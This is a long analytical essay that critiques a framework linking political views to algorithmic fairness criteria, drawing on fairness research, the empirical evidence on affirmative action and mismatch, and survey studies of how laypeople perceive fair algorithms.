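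Hertweck and colleagues call the two problems measurement bias and life's bias. Measurement bias distorts how merit is recorded, so the data don't accurately reflect people's abilities. Life's bias comes earlier and covers everything after birth that causes people with the same potential to develop different abilities, such as the quality of their schools.

They illustrate the distinction with an example from Binns, in which women have worse records of repaying loans than men. One possible reason is that lenders were more lenient with men who paid late, which is measurement bias. A bank that corrected for it would discover good customers it had been turning away. Another is that women are more often single parents and have less money to spare, which is life's bias. The records are then accurate, and a bank that adjusted them would lend to people who could not repay. Cheaper childcare would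 help these women more than a loan they are likely to default on.

The 60 to 40 gap at the invented college could come from either problem. If the test is wrong and 50 people in each group are qualified, the college loses nothing by admitting the right 50 from each. If the test is right and bad schools caused the gap, equal numbers mean admitting ten people from group 2 who are not yet ready. They may still deserve their places, but they will need help. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests summer classes or introductory courses that assume less background knowledge. A college that confused the two problems could give remedial classes to students who don't need them, or let unprepared students fail.

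Lam's diagrams obscure this difference because they color both merit and the data red. He writes in one place that affirmative action corrects for bias in the data and in another that it corrects for deficiencies in merit. But anyone who wants to reward merit, including people on the right, should want to fix measurement bias. Someone who adds ten points to scores that are ten points too low is making an external attribution and also satisfying the right's formula, D ⊥ A | W.

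Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, accuse the whole field of a similar confusion. To a statistician, a measurement is biased if it departs from the true value. In fair machine learning, they argue, researchers call a result biased if it departs from equality between groups, even when the true values are unequal. This makes a moral judgment look like a statistical finding. They call the mistake an is-ought fallacy, which means inferring what ought to be from premises only about what is.

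They are right about the ambiguity, although the moral judgment may still be correct. Either side can also commit the fallacy. For example, a test's accuracy does not imply that a college ought to choose students by it.

### Accurate records and equal groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, tried to work out which rules follow from which beliefs. They distinguish the qualities a decision ought to depend on (W, in Lam's notation), the recorded versions of those qualities (X), and the decision itself (D). Since nobody can observe W, anyone designing a fair rule has to assume something about it.

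One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the distances between people up to a small error. Suppose the recorded distance between any two applicants differs from the true distance by at most δ, and the college's rule distorts the recorded distance by at most δ′. The distance between the two decisions then differs from the true distance by at most δ + δ′. If δ is 0.02 and δ′ is 0.03, two applicants who are 0.10 apart in merit receive decisions at most 0.15 apart.

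So if the records are accurate, a college can treat similar people similarly by treating people with similar records similarly. Friedler and colleagues also prove that this guarantee fails for a plain yes-or-no decision, because it requires a cutoff and two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of merit (formally, the Earthmover distance between the two distributions is close to zero). Any sizable gap between the groups in the records must then be an error, and a college removes it by giving both groups the same pattern of decisions. Friedler and colleagues call this non-discrimination, meaning that the path from merit to decision does not distort the relation between the groups.

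This resembles Lam's account of right and left, with proofs added, but the two assumptions are not opposites. One is about the records and the other is about the groups, so a person can accept both, either or neither.

| | Groups equal in merit | Groups unequal in merit |
|---|---|---|
| **Records accurate** | There is no gap, and a blind rule produces equal rates | The gap is real, and a blind rule treats similar people similarly |
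| **Records distorted** | The gap is an error, and equal rates can correct it | The records misstate a real gap, and neither rule is right |

Neither unawareness nor equal selection rates works in the bottom right cell. Suppose 55 people in group 1 and 45 in group 2 are qualified, but the test shows 60 and 40. Unawareness admits five too few people from group 2, and equal selection rates admit five too many. Friedler and colleagues describe a case of this kind and conclude that both rules discriminate, in opposite directions. The belief that a test exaggerates a real difference is not unusual, but Lam's table has no column for people who hold it.

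Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may really differ in merit, but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the causes of the difference were outside their members' control. The researchers use one axiom for both readings, arguing that the mathematics is the same.

Hertweck and colleagues object that the readings can lead to opposite recommendations. They add an earlier stage to the model, the potential that people have at birth. Suppose two groups are born with equal potential but go to unequal schools. By age 18 they actually differ in merit, so "we're all equal" is false if it refers to merit. Equal selection rates would then be unfair by Friedler and colleagues' definition, since equally able applicants would get different decisions. But if "we're all equal" is a principle about how to treat people who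 had unequal schools, it may call for equal rates. If a better test still found a gap, that would be evidence against the factual claim but not against the moral principle.

Even what counts as merit depends on values. Friedler and colleagues imagine a college that rewards achievement at the time of admission, one that looks for potential at birth, and one that tries to equalize the chances of different social classes. The staff of all three could agree about what caused the gap in test scores.

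### What a belief about causes leaves open

To get from bad schools to affirmative action, a person has to accept something like the following:

1. Worse schools caused the gap between the groups.
2. It was unjust that one group had worse schools.
3. Colleges ought to make up for that injustice.
4. They may use applicants' group membership to do it.

Only the claim about what caused the gap is an attribution in Lam's sense. The others are about values, and people who agree about the schools can disagree about any of them.

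Hertweck and colleagues mention parents who read bedtime stories to their children, which may raise the children's IQ scores. The advantage is external, since children don't choose their parents. Yet some philosophers do not consider it unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. A person who agrees with them can attribute a gap between groups entirely to upbringing and still think a college has nothing to correct.

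Another question is who should remedy the disadvantage. Tang and colleagues distinguish corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer makes amends to a victim, from distributive justice, which concerns how to share goods among everyone. A college that used to exclude group 2 owes amends for its own conduct, but a college founded last year has wronged nobody, and its trustees might say that the government should improve the schools. Bothmann and colleagues point out that a person's level of education usually has more than one cause, so a society has to decide which causes it will take responsibility for, a decision that research into the causes can inform but not settle.

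Finally, someone may accept that the schools were unjust and that colleges should help, but reject on principle any use of race. They might think a public institution should never sort citizens by race, even for a good purpose, because doing so is wrong in itself or because officials will eventually abuse it. Lam would expect this person's view of the causes to put them on the left, but they choose unawareness as their rule.

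They need not give up on helping, either. A Texas law guarantees students in the top 10 percent of their high school class admission to state-funded universities. The rule does not consider race, but it helps students from weak schools because it compares them with their classmates. *Relative notions of fairness* treats it as an example of accounting for past opportunity. It is a blind rule that rests on an external attribution, a combination the mapping does not cover.

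The opposite combination is possible too. From 2001 to 2011, Northern Ireland's police had to recruit equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics from a pool of qualified candidates. The commission that proposed this, under Chris Patten, argued that the police needed to reflect the community in order to win its support. A person could back the policy while believing that the entrance tests were accurate and that few Catholics had joined because few had wanted to. Their reason would be about the effect on policing, not about correcting anybody's record. (The policy equalized the numbers recruited, which is the same as equalizing selection rates only if equal numbers of each group apply.)

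A university could reason the same way if it thought that students learn more in a mixed class, or that a divided country needs leaders from every group. Its trustees might see no injustice in the gap. Lam's diagrams leave out such goals because they show affirmative action only as a way to cancel bias.

Hertweck and colleagues extend the point with two invented cases. In one case, pollution makes a disorder more common in a particular group because discrimination has kept mothers from that group in poor neighborhoods near chemical factories. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes regular migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which children need it. Nobody should want equal treatment rates here, even though injustice caused the gap in illness, because equal rates would mean refusing the cure to a child who needs it or giving migraines to one who doesn't.

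In the other case, a city sends drones to find people trapped by a flood. One group lives mainly in the crowded center, where a drone is much more likely to find someone, and the other lives mainly in the suburbs. A program that maximizes the number of people saved gives the first group ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the two groups should have more equal chances, even if no injustice put anyone in the suburbs and even if somewhat fewer people are saved. They admit that their argument is less secure here than in the other case.

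The medical case has limited relevance to college admissions, because everyone in the medical case wants an accurate decision, whereas most applicants want a place whether or not they are qualified. But the cases do show that a sensible rule depends partly on how the decision affects people, and no theory about the origin of the gap can establish those effects.

An internal explanation also leaves questions open, because it has to apply to groups as well as individuals. Lam moves from a lazy student to a disparity between groups without comment. If two groups start with equal potential and members of one study less on average, something must have caused that difference, and no individual member chose it. Hertweck and colleagues raise this as a reason to doubt that a group could ever be solely to blame for such a gap. One could reply that people are responsible for their choices even when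 a culture encourages those choices, but that is another value premise, which people on the right often accept and people on the left often reject.

### Three accounts of equal opportunity

Philosophers have more detailed ways to classify these disagreements. Accounts of equality of opportunity differ over which of a person's advantages may count in a competition for a job or a college place. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) apply three of these accounts to algorithms in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*.

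| Account | What may affect success | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Relevant qualifications, however people acquired them | Irrelevant criteria and tests that misjudge one group |
| Rawlsian | Talent and motivation | Unequal opportunities from childhood onward |
| Luck egalitarian | Responsible choices | Any disadvantage that people did not choose |

Formal equality of opportunity resembles the position Lam assigns to the right, and Arif Khan and colleagues connect it with ignoring protected attributes. But it also requires accurate tests. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that the SAT overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates that of students who can't. Using such a test violates formal equality of opportunity even if the college never looks at anyone's group. Wanting colleges to ignore race is therefore different from wanting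 the best-qualified applicant to win, though Lam groups the two views together.

Its weakness is that it ignores how people became qualified. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which anyone may compete to be a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The contest is formally fair. The winners then gain experience that helps them win again. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls a version of this "discrimination laundering", in which one employer illegally refuses to train women and a second then legally prefers better-trained men.

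The Rawlsian account, named after John Rawls, holds that equally talented and motivated children should have equal prospects whether they are born rich or poor. It attributes inequality to external causes and offers a left-wing remedy, better schools. But as Arif Khan and colleagues point out, it is too late to provide better schools by the time an algorithm is judging applicants.

*Relative notions of fairness* describes a similar "broad view" and compares it with a "middle view", under which colleges themselves should make allowances for past disadvantage. The burden falls on taxpayers under the broad view and on the college under the middle view, though the college may pass it on to other applicants. The middle view can also become implausible in extreme cases, since it might require a bank to approve a large loan for someone who would have been able to repay it if not for past disadvantage.

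Lam's left column fits the middle view much better than the broad one. A social democrat could want high taxes, excellent schools in poor districts and color-blind admissions. According to the textbook, the broad view doesn't obviously conflict with judging applicants by their present qualifications, because with equal schooling the deserving applicants would already look qualified. The textbook adds that people who favor judging by qualifications might strongly object to the redistribution. Lam's systems map, by contrast, lists socialism and affirmative action on one side and capitalism and unawareness on the other.

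Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls. They argue that people should not lose out because they were born less gifted, since nobody chooses their talents any more than they choose their parents. Rawls would accept inequalities that come from talent if they benefit the worst-off. Both views count as left-wing, so the left-right distinction doesn't capture this disagreement.

However, luck egalitarianism does not directly imply equal selection rates. A luck egalitarian comparing a surgeon's daughter from group 2 with a cleaner's son from group 1 would want to consider everything in their lives that they did not choose, and group membership is only a rough guide to that. It is also very hard to tell luck from choice, as the example of the student who gives up after bad teaching shows.

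All three accounts are hard to turn into a formula. Arif Khan and colleagues report that researchers have used both equal selection rates and equalized odds to represent Rawls's view, by assuming that talent and motivation are spread equally across groups. *Relative notions of fairness* links equal selection rates with the broad view and equal error rates with the middle view, and calls the first link tenuous. These criteria can conflict, so an engineer who agrees with Rawls still has to choose between them.

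The accounts also leave out supporters of mixed police forces, whose goal isn't opportunity, and libertarians. On the strict libertarian view, a private employer may hire whomever it likes, even on the basis of race. Lam places libertarians on the right, along with unawareness, but a strict libertarian would object to a law requiring private colleges to practice it.

### Preserving or transforming existing inequality

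Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness criteria by a test that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. They call a criterion bias-preserving if an algorithm that perfectly reproduces the results in its training data would always satisfy it, and bias-transforming if such an algorithm could fail it.

Suppose the invented college trains an algorithm on its past decisions, which admitted 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2. If those decisions serve as the outcome Y, an algorithm that copies them perfectly makes no mistakes about either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, D ⊥ A | Y, whatever the reasons behind the decisions. It fails equal selection rates because it still admits 60 people from one group and 40 from the other. Equalized odds is therefore bias-preserving, and equal selection rates are bias-transforming.

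The three researchers were writing about EU law, which they interpret as aiming to reduce actual inequality as well as prevent unequal treatment. They argue that an organization should have to justify using a bias-preserving criterion where it knows inequality exists.

Their division shows that critics in the COMPAS dispute challenged racial inequality with a criterion that takes the official records as its standard, which a left-right scale would miss. ProPublica complained that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to get high-risk scores. A perfect predictor would give none of those defendants a high score, so equal error rates of this kind are bias-preserving. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, an algorithm could satisfy ProPublica's measure by predicting the resulting records perfectly.

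But "bias" again covers two situations. Equalized odds counts as bias-preserving both when Y records a prejudiced committee's decisions and when it records whether borrowers repaid their loans. Only the committee's records contain a prejudice, which a model repeats by reproducing them. Reproducing the repayment records means predicting correctly who repaid.

Transforming the status quo also doesn't always mean moving left. Suppose a college's committees used to reject qualified members of group 2 openly because of their group. An algorithm could treat applicants with identical records differently, as the committees did, only by using group membership, which unawareness forbids. Unawareness, the rule Lam assigns to the right, would therefore break with that college's past practice.

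## The long-run model and its verdict on affirmative action

Unawareness could end a college's open discrimination in a single admissions season, but the effects of past discrimination would remain in later applicants' records. A causal diagram can't show how long those effects last, because its arrows can't form a loop. Lam therefore adds a causal loop diagram, in which one year's outcomes become part of a later year's data. This kind of diagram comes from system dynamics, the study of how systems change through feedback.

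He concludes that affirmative action closes the gap between groups in the short run but leaves the disadvantaged group behind in the long run. Unawareness harms that group at first but is neutral in the long run.

### Three feedback loops

An arrow in Lam's loop diagram has a plus sign if the two variables it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so it amplifies a change. A loop with an odd number is balancing, so it counteracts the change.

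Lam combines three standard patterns. In "success to the successful", two groups are equally capable but one starts with more resources. That group does better, its better record justifies giving it still more, and the other group falls further behind. Lam equates this pattern with unawareness, because a college that looks only at records would behave this way.

"Limits to success" adds a ceiling, so the leading group eventually gains little from further resources and the other group has a chance to catch up.

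The last pattern is "shifting the burden", also called addiction, in which a quick outside remedy relieves a symptom and distracts people from a slower internal cure. Here the symptom is the gap in decisions, the outside remedy is affirmative action, and the internal cure is to improve merit. If borrowers default on loans they got through a preference, their group's record worsens, which can lead the group to demand stronger preferences. Members who think the measure of merit is biased may also put less effort into meeting it.

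Lam then adds up the effects, giving a plus sign to those that favor the disadvantaged group. The signs refer to the actual gap, whether or not anyone considers it fair.

| Policy | Direct effect | Indirect, short run | Total, short run | Indirect, long run | Total, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affirmative action | + | − | 0 | − − | − |
| Unawareness | 0 | − | − | − + | 0 |
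| Supremacism | − | − | − − | − | − − |

### Why the verdict reverses

For the short run, Lam counts only success to the successful. For the long run he adds the other two patterns, but he counts the benefit of the ceiling only under unawareness and the harm of dependence only under affirmative action. It makes sense to count dependence only under affirmative action, since nobody can depend on a preference that doesn't exist. But counting the ceiling only under unawareness is harder to justify, because if the leading group's gains level off, they should do so under either policy.

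This choice determines the result. Lam in effect counts each sign as one unit when he adds a minus and a plus to get zero, and the same arithmetic gives these long-run totals for other combinations:

| Patterns added for the long run | Unawareness | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0 |
| Ceiling, under both policies | 0 | +1 |
| Dependence | −1 | −1 |
| Dependence, and ceiling under both policies | 0 | 0 |
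| Dependence, and ceiling under unawareness only (Lam) | 0 | −1 |

The bottom row is the only one in which the disadvantaged group does worse under affirmative action than under unawareness. Lam could reply that affirmative action moves resources away from the leading group, which might then never reach its ceiling. Whether that happens depends on how close the ceiling is, and the diagram contains no numbers.

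Without numbers, we can't tell what a minus and a plus add up to. Suppose the invented college practices unawareness and each generation inherits a fraction k of the previous generation's 20-point gap. After three generations the gap is 20 × k³. If k is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points. If k is 0.9, it is still about 15 points, and if k is 1.1, it grows to about 27. Lam's zero requires the gap to disappear, and he offers no data showing that it would.

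Lam's two objections are also in tension. He argues that affirmative action does little for outcomes because the arrow from decision to outcome, D → Y, is weak compared with the arrow from merit, W → Y. But "success to the successful" depends on that same effect of decisions on outcomes. If admission does little for a student, rejection does little harm, and an early advantage should not compound very much. If admission does a lot, affirmative action should start a cycle of success for the disadvantaged group, a benefit that Lam's table leaves out.

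Specialists in system dynamics have long warned about diagrams of this kind. In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson criticizes reading every arrow as "same direction" or "opposite direction". He finds this reading in work by Daniel Kim, the source for Lam's patterns. It fails for anything that accumulates. In an epidemic where nobody recovers, the number of sick people keeps rising while the rate of new infections falls. A family's wealth can likewise keep growing in a year when the family saves less than before. Richardson recommends plus and minus signs that can also mean "adds to" and "subtracts from". Lam uses plus and minus signs but defines them by direction, so the problem remains.

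Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, argue that turning such a diagram into a computer simulation is nearly always worthwhile. Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, is less convinced that numbers add enough to justify the effort. Lam can reasonably side with Coyle if he wants the diagram to start a discussion, but a diagram without a simulation is much less useful for deciding which of two opposing effects is larger.

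### The American case study

Lam applies the diagram to racial inequality in the United States. He starts with median household incomes in 2021, which were $100,573 for Asian, $74,932 for white, $57,671 for Hispanic and $48,297 for Black households. He accepts that slavery, segregation and the Chinese Exclusion Act created unjust gaps, and that white and Asian Americans still have advantages such as better-funded schools.

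But Lam thinks affirmative action may make matters worse. His main argument is mismatch, the theory that students admitted through a preference would do better at a less selective college, among classmates with similar preparation. He adds that preferences may encourage people to see themselves as victims and give up on improving their skills.

His counterexample is Asian Americans, who he argues have not historically benefited from affirmative action yet overtook white Americans by investing in education. He also argues that Black Americans have benefited most from it but have had the worst outcomes. He concludes that affirmative action should be temporary at most, with a plan to return to unawareness.

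The comparison between groups is weak evidence for this. Universities introduced preferences for groups that were already badly off, so we would expect the recipients to have lower incomes even if the preferences helped. Lam mentions that Asian immigrants often come to the United States for education or better careers. The success of an engineer who arrives with a degree is poor evidence of how an admissions rule affects families who were already there. Lam also suggests that affirmative action may have made Asian Americans work harder by putting them at a disadvantage. This fits poorly with "success to the successful", in which being held back makes a group fall further behind.

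His conclusion still allows one kind of preference. A lender could use group membership to correct data that overstate a group's risk of default, as long as this did not widen the gap in outcomes. This is like adding ten points to test scores that are ten points too low.

The case study appears in both the first version of the paper, from December 2024, and the 2025 conference version, but the paper's conclusion changed. The first version ends by arguing that personal responsibility matters at least as much to racial disparities as history and social structure. The 2025 version drops that passage and emphasizes that policymakers on both sides can use the framework. But its case study says that programs under the Biden administration would have created a "racially segregated economic system", which few Democrats would accept as a description of their aims.

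A framework can be neutral even if its inventor isn't. Lam's causal diagrams come fairly close to neutrality because he draws a separate one for each set of beliefs. For the long run, however, he draws only one loop diagram, with no separate version for the left, and presents its results as independent of anyone's prior beliefs about bias.

It would be easy to draw one. Graduates earn more, move to districts with better schools and know people who can help their children find work, so admitting more students from group 2 now could raise the next generation's merit. Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* describes a proposal for "reparative algorithms" that assumes discrimination is entrenched and compounding. On that assumption, ending preferences early would let the gap grow again. Sterman (2002), whose textbook Lam cites, warns in *All Models Are Wrong*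 that a model's most important assumptions are often the things it leaves out, and that warning applies to both drawings.

### Evidence on mismatch

Whether mismatch occurs is an empirical question. Richard Sander, a law professor whose work Lam cites, made the best-known case that it does in 2004, using data on students who entered American law schools in 1991. Black students at selective schools tended to get low grades, and students with low grades failed the bar exam more often. Sander estimated that ending racial preferences would have produced about 8 percent more Black lawyers, because students would have learned more at schools that matched their preparation.

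For much of his argument, he compared Black students with white students who had similar credentials but attended less selective schools. Anything else that made law school harder for Black students could therefore look like mismatch. Daniel Ho instead compared similarly qualified Black students at more and less selective schools and found no detectable effect on passing the bar. Jesse Rothstein and Albert Yoon found no mismatch among Black students with moderate or strong credentials. They could not rule it out for those with the weakest credentials, many of whom would not have entered any law school without a preference.

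California offers a better test because its rules changed suddenly. Proposition 209 ended race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities in 1998. Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked the records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which estimates the effect of the ban as

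(minority applicants after − before) − (other applicants after − before)

Subtracting the change among white and Asian applicants removes anything that affected everybody, such as a recession. The method assumes that the outcomes of the two sets of applicants would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

The ban pushed minority applicants into less selective colleges, and Bleemer found that they became less likely to earn a degree, including in science and engineering. If mismatch were the main effect of preferences, they should have gained instead. The decline in degrees was greatest among the less qualified applicants, whom mismatch theory expects to benefit most from the ban. Between the ages of 24 and 34, minority applicants also earned about 5 percent less a year, with nearly all of the loss among Hispanic applicants. Bleemer estimates that affirmative action benefited minority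 applicants more than it harmed the white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Other evidence from the same university system supports mismatch. *Affirmative action and university fit* reports that minority graduation rates rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. It attributes 18 percent of that increase, or about 0.8 percentage points, to a better match between students and campuses. In a study of science degrees, Peter Arcidiacono, Esteban Aucejo and Joseph Hotz estimated that less-prepared minority students at the most selective campuses would have been more likely to complete a science degree at a less selective one. This is probably the best evidence for mismatch, because it concerns subjects in which each course builds on the last.

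A college's graduation rate can rise while its number of graduates falls. If 650 of 1,000 enrolled students graduate before a ban and 560 of 800 do so afterwards, the rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, but there are 90 fewer graduates. Some of the 200 students who no longer enroll will graduate elsewhere, so a researcher has to follow them too. Bleemer did, which makes the study a better guide to the overall effect of a ban. The study doesn't rule out mismatch for some students in some subjects. The direct disagreement over science degrees is still unresolved, and it depends partly on whether one trusts a comparison across years more than a model of how each student would have done on another campus.

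The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions allows a larger test of mismatch, but the evidence so far is mainly about who enrolls. In the first class admitted after the ruling, the Black share fell from an average of 13 percent to 5 percent at MIT and from 11 to 3 percent at Amherst College, while at Yale it stayed at 14 percent. That class entered in 2024 and most of its members will not graduate until 2028, so it is too early to confirm or refute mismatch.

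### Whether preferences discourage effort

Lam's dependence loop also predicts that preferences weaken a group's reasons to become qualified. In a 1993 model, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury worked out when this could happen. Lam cites a later book by Loury but not the model, though it supports his worry much better than the loop diagram does.

In the model, two groups have equal ability. Each person decides whether to pay for training, and employers see only the result of an imperfect test of who trained. If employers expect few members of a group to have trained, they demand a better test result from that group. Its members then benefit from training less often, so fewer of them train, and the employers' low expectations come true.

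Some invented numbers show how. Of the people who train, half pass the test clearly and half get an unclear result. Of those who don't train, 20 percent get an unclear result and the rest fail. An employer hires people with unclear results only if it expects at least 60 percent of them to have trained. The cost of training varies from person to person, so the share who train depends on how much training improves their chance of a job. To get the percentage who train, take the number of percentage points that training adds to that chance and subtract 20.

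The employer trusts group 1 and hires its members even when their test results are unclear. A trained member is certain to get a job and an untrained one has a 20 percent chance, so training raises the chance of being hired by 80 percentage points, and 60 percent of the group trains. The employer distrusts group 2 and hires only those who clearly pass. Training raises their chance by 50 points, and 30 percent of them train. Both policies suit the employer because, among people with unclear results, 79 percent in group 1 have trained but only 52 percent in group 2.

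The employer now hires 68 of every 100 people in group 1 and 15 of every 100 in group 2. If the law requires equal hiring rates, and group 2 is so small that the employer does not change its standard for group 1, there are two possible results.

| Group 2, per 100 people | Trained | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 30 | 15 |
| Equal rates, stereotype disappears | 60 | 68 |
| Equal rates, stereotype persists | 20 | 68 |

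If the stereotype persists, the employer fills the quota by hiring half of the people who fail the test. An untrained person then has a 60 percent chance of a job, and training raises that chance by only 40 percentage points, so fewer people train than before the law. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. It is very close to what Lam means by dependence, and hiring would fall again whenever the preference ended.

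A smaller preference works better in this example. If the law required only 44 hires from group 2, the employer could comply by accepting unclear results. Training would add 80 points, 60 percent of the group would train, and the employer would soon want to hire 68 without being required to. A blind rule would also work, because the employer would have to treat unclear results from both groups alike. In the model, then, a preference can be temporary, as Lam hopes, or permanent, as he fears, depending on magnitudes that his diagram omits.

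Evidence from high schools does little to support the fear. Kate Antonovics and Ben Backes found that California's ban had little effect on racial gaps in test scores and grades before college, although Lam's loop implies the gaps should have narrowed. Mitra Akhtari, Natalie Bau and Jean-William Laliberté studied Texas and two other states where a 2003 ruling allowed universities to use racial preferences again. Racial gaps in high school achievement narrowed after the preferences returned.

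## Whether people's politics predict the criteria they favour

If the mapping holds, people on the left should prefer a rule that favors disadvantaged groups, and people on the right should prefer one that treats groups alike. It also predicts that hardly anyone outside the far right will approve of favoring a group that is already ahead. Evidence about the effects of affirmative action doesn't show who supports it, because a policy can work well and still be unpopular.

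### Hiring and bail algorithms described in words

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They recruited American adults online, 598 for an experiment on hiring and 595 for one on bail. All participants read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions and recommended whom to interview or release.

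A control group received no further description of the algorithm. Each of the other participants read one of three descriptions, chosen at random. In the first, the algorithm gave people with similar qualifications (or similar criminal records) the same chance whatever their group. In the second, it gave members of historically marginalized groups a better chance, and in the third, members of historically privileged groups. The descriptions did not name any groups and avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory".

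Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6, along with its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it. On fairness, the average ratings differed from the control group's as follows:

| The algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Treats groups alike | +0.67 | +1.14 |
| Favors marginalized groups | −0.55 | −0.85 |
| Favors privileged groups | −1.44 | −1.09 |

In hiring, people clearly thought it worse to favor the privileged than to favor the marginalized, but in bail decisions the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

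Participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal. Their politics made no detectable difference to how they rated equal treatment. In both experiments, liberals condemned favoring the privileged more strongly than conservatives did. In hiring, liberals also had more trust in and support for the algorithm that favored marginalized groups, although they did not reliably rate it as fairer than conservatives did.

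Lima and colleagues conclude that in hiring, liberals viewed favoring the marginalized as positively as equal treatment, while conservatives viewed it as negatively as favoring the privileged. Their estimates support the conclusion about conservatives much better than the one about liberals. The table shows roughly how many points higher people at each end of the political scale rated equal treatment than each alternative in hiring. Each figure is the average gap between the algorithms' ratings, adjusted for how much that gap changes with each step along the scale.

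| Lead of equal treatment over | Most conservative | Most liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring the marginalized, fairness | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Favoring the marginalized, support | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Favoring the privileged, fairness | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Favoring the privileged, support | 1.0 | 2.6 |

These figures assume that ratings change linearly across the scale, and any of them could be off by half a point or more. Still, even the most liberal participants seem to have preferred equal treatment. They differed from conservatives mainly in how much worse they thought it was to favor the privileged.

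Political differences in the ratings were also small compared with the differences between algorithms that liberals and conservatives agreed on. In hiring, the choice of algorithm accounted for roughly 15 to 20 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, while differences in how liberals and conservatives responded to the algorithms accounted for 2 to 3 percent.

In bail, the political differences ran in the same direction as in hiring but were not statistically significant. The two sets of estimates are close enough that chance could explain the difference between them, so they do not establish that politics matters in hiring but not in bail.

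Race had a clearer effect in the bail experiment. Nonwhite participants rated the algorithm that favored marginalized groups 0.79 points fairer than white participants did, and supported it 0.94 points more. The hiring experiment showed no reliable gap of this kind. Lima and colleagues suggest that Americans think of race first when they think about injustice in the courts, but also think of sex and sexual orientation when they think about discrimination in hiring. Even so, the estimates imply that nonwhite participants rated equal treatment in bail decisions as fairer than favoring marginalized groups, by more than a point.

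### How the descriptions fit the mapping

Liberals and conservatives both supported equal treatment, which Lam assigns to the right. But the participants read that people with similar qualifications had equal chances, which is close to the formula D ⊥ A | W, so they were not approving unawareness itself. A college that adds ten points to one group's scores because the test underestimates that group by ten points also fits that description. The experiments don't show whether people would let an algorithm use group membership to achieve equal treatment.

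The affirmative action cell fits only in part. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to favor marginalized groups in hiring, as Lam would expect, but they did not prefer this to equal treatment. The wording may have made them less favorable. Participants read that the algorithm "was found to be prioritizing" certain groups, which sounds like a discovered fault. Someone who supports deliberate, public affirmative action could reasonably dislike a hidden preference that nobody chose. The description also did not mention selection rates, so it did not test D ⊥ A, the formula in Lam's left column.

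Favoring the privileged among people with similar records is close to what most people would mean by supremacism in an admissions or hiring rule. Conservatives rejected it, rating it about a point below equal treatment. They rejected it less firmly than liberals did, but rated it about the same as favoring the marginalized, which suggests they object to preferences in general. These results are weak evidence about the far right, because the political scale stopped at "conservative", an online sample of this size would include few committed supremacists, and those few might not have answered honestly.

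No participant read about a lottery, so the far-left cell remains untested.

### Telling people about injustice

Lam expects people who think the data are biased to want a correction. Lima and colleagues tried to change what people thought. Some participants read two paragraphs about how employers or courts had long discriminated against marginalized groups, then rated how fair hiring or bail decisions were in their country. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither.

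People who read the paragraphs on bail rated bail decisions about half a point less fair, on a seven-point scale, than people who only answered the questions, but they did not rate any of the algorithms differently. The paragraphs on hiring barely changed people's beliefs, so the hiring experiment is a weaker test of whether changing beliefs changes how people rate algorithms.

The bail result is weak evidence against the idea that people's beliefs lead directly to the rules they favour. If one step in belief moved support for affirmative action by a fifth of a point, half a step would move it by a tenth, and experiments of this size would probably not detect that. People might also agree that courts have been unjust and still think that a risk score should depend only on risk.

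An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, by the same researchers, reports a hiring experiment with 716 people. Information about past injustice made participants from historically advantaged groups more negative about discriminatory algorithms and participants from disadvantaged groups more positive about them. The second result is hard to explain with any simple theory.

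Lima and colleagues think the disagreement over affirmative algorithms comes partly from different ideas about who is marginalized. They asked participants which groups came to mind. About 82 percent mentioned racial minorities, 23 percent women or men, 16 percent people on low incomes and 13 percent LGBTQ+ people. In hiring, liberals were more likely to mention each of these. In bail, white participants were less likely than others to mention racial minorities.

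This fits the pattern of ratings, but it does not show that beliefs about marginalization caused the ratings. Some other value might lead liberals both to name more groups and to support more preferences. The sample leaned only slightly liberal and 82 percent of it named racial minorities, so many who did were presumably moderates or conservatives. They could accept that a group had been marginalized without wanting an algorithm to favor it.

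### Which facts an algorithm may use

Asking people which inputs they accept is a more exact test of support for unawareness. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) did this for bail decisions in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*. They asked 329 Americans whether it was fair for an algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant, including prior offenses, the current charge, juvenile crimes, age, sex and race. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

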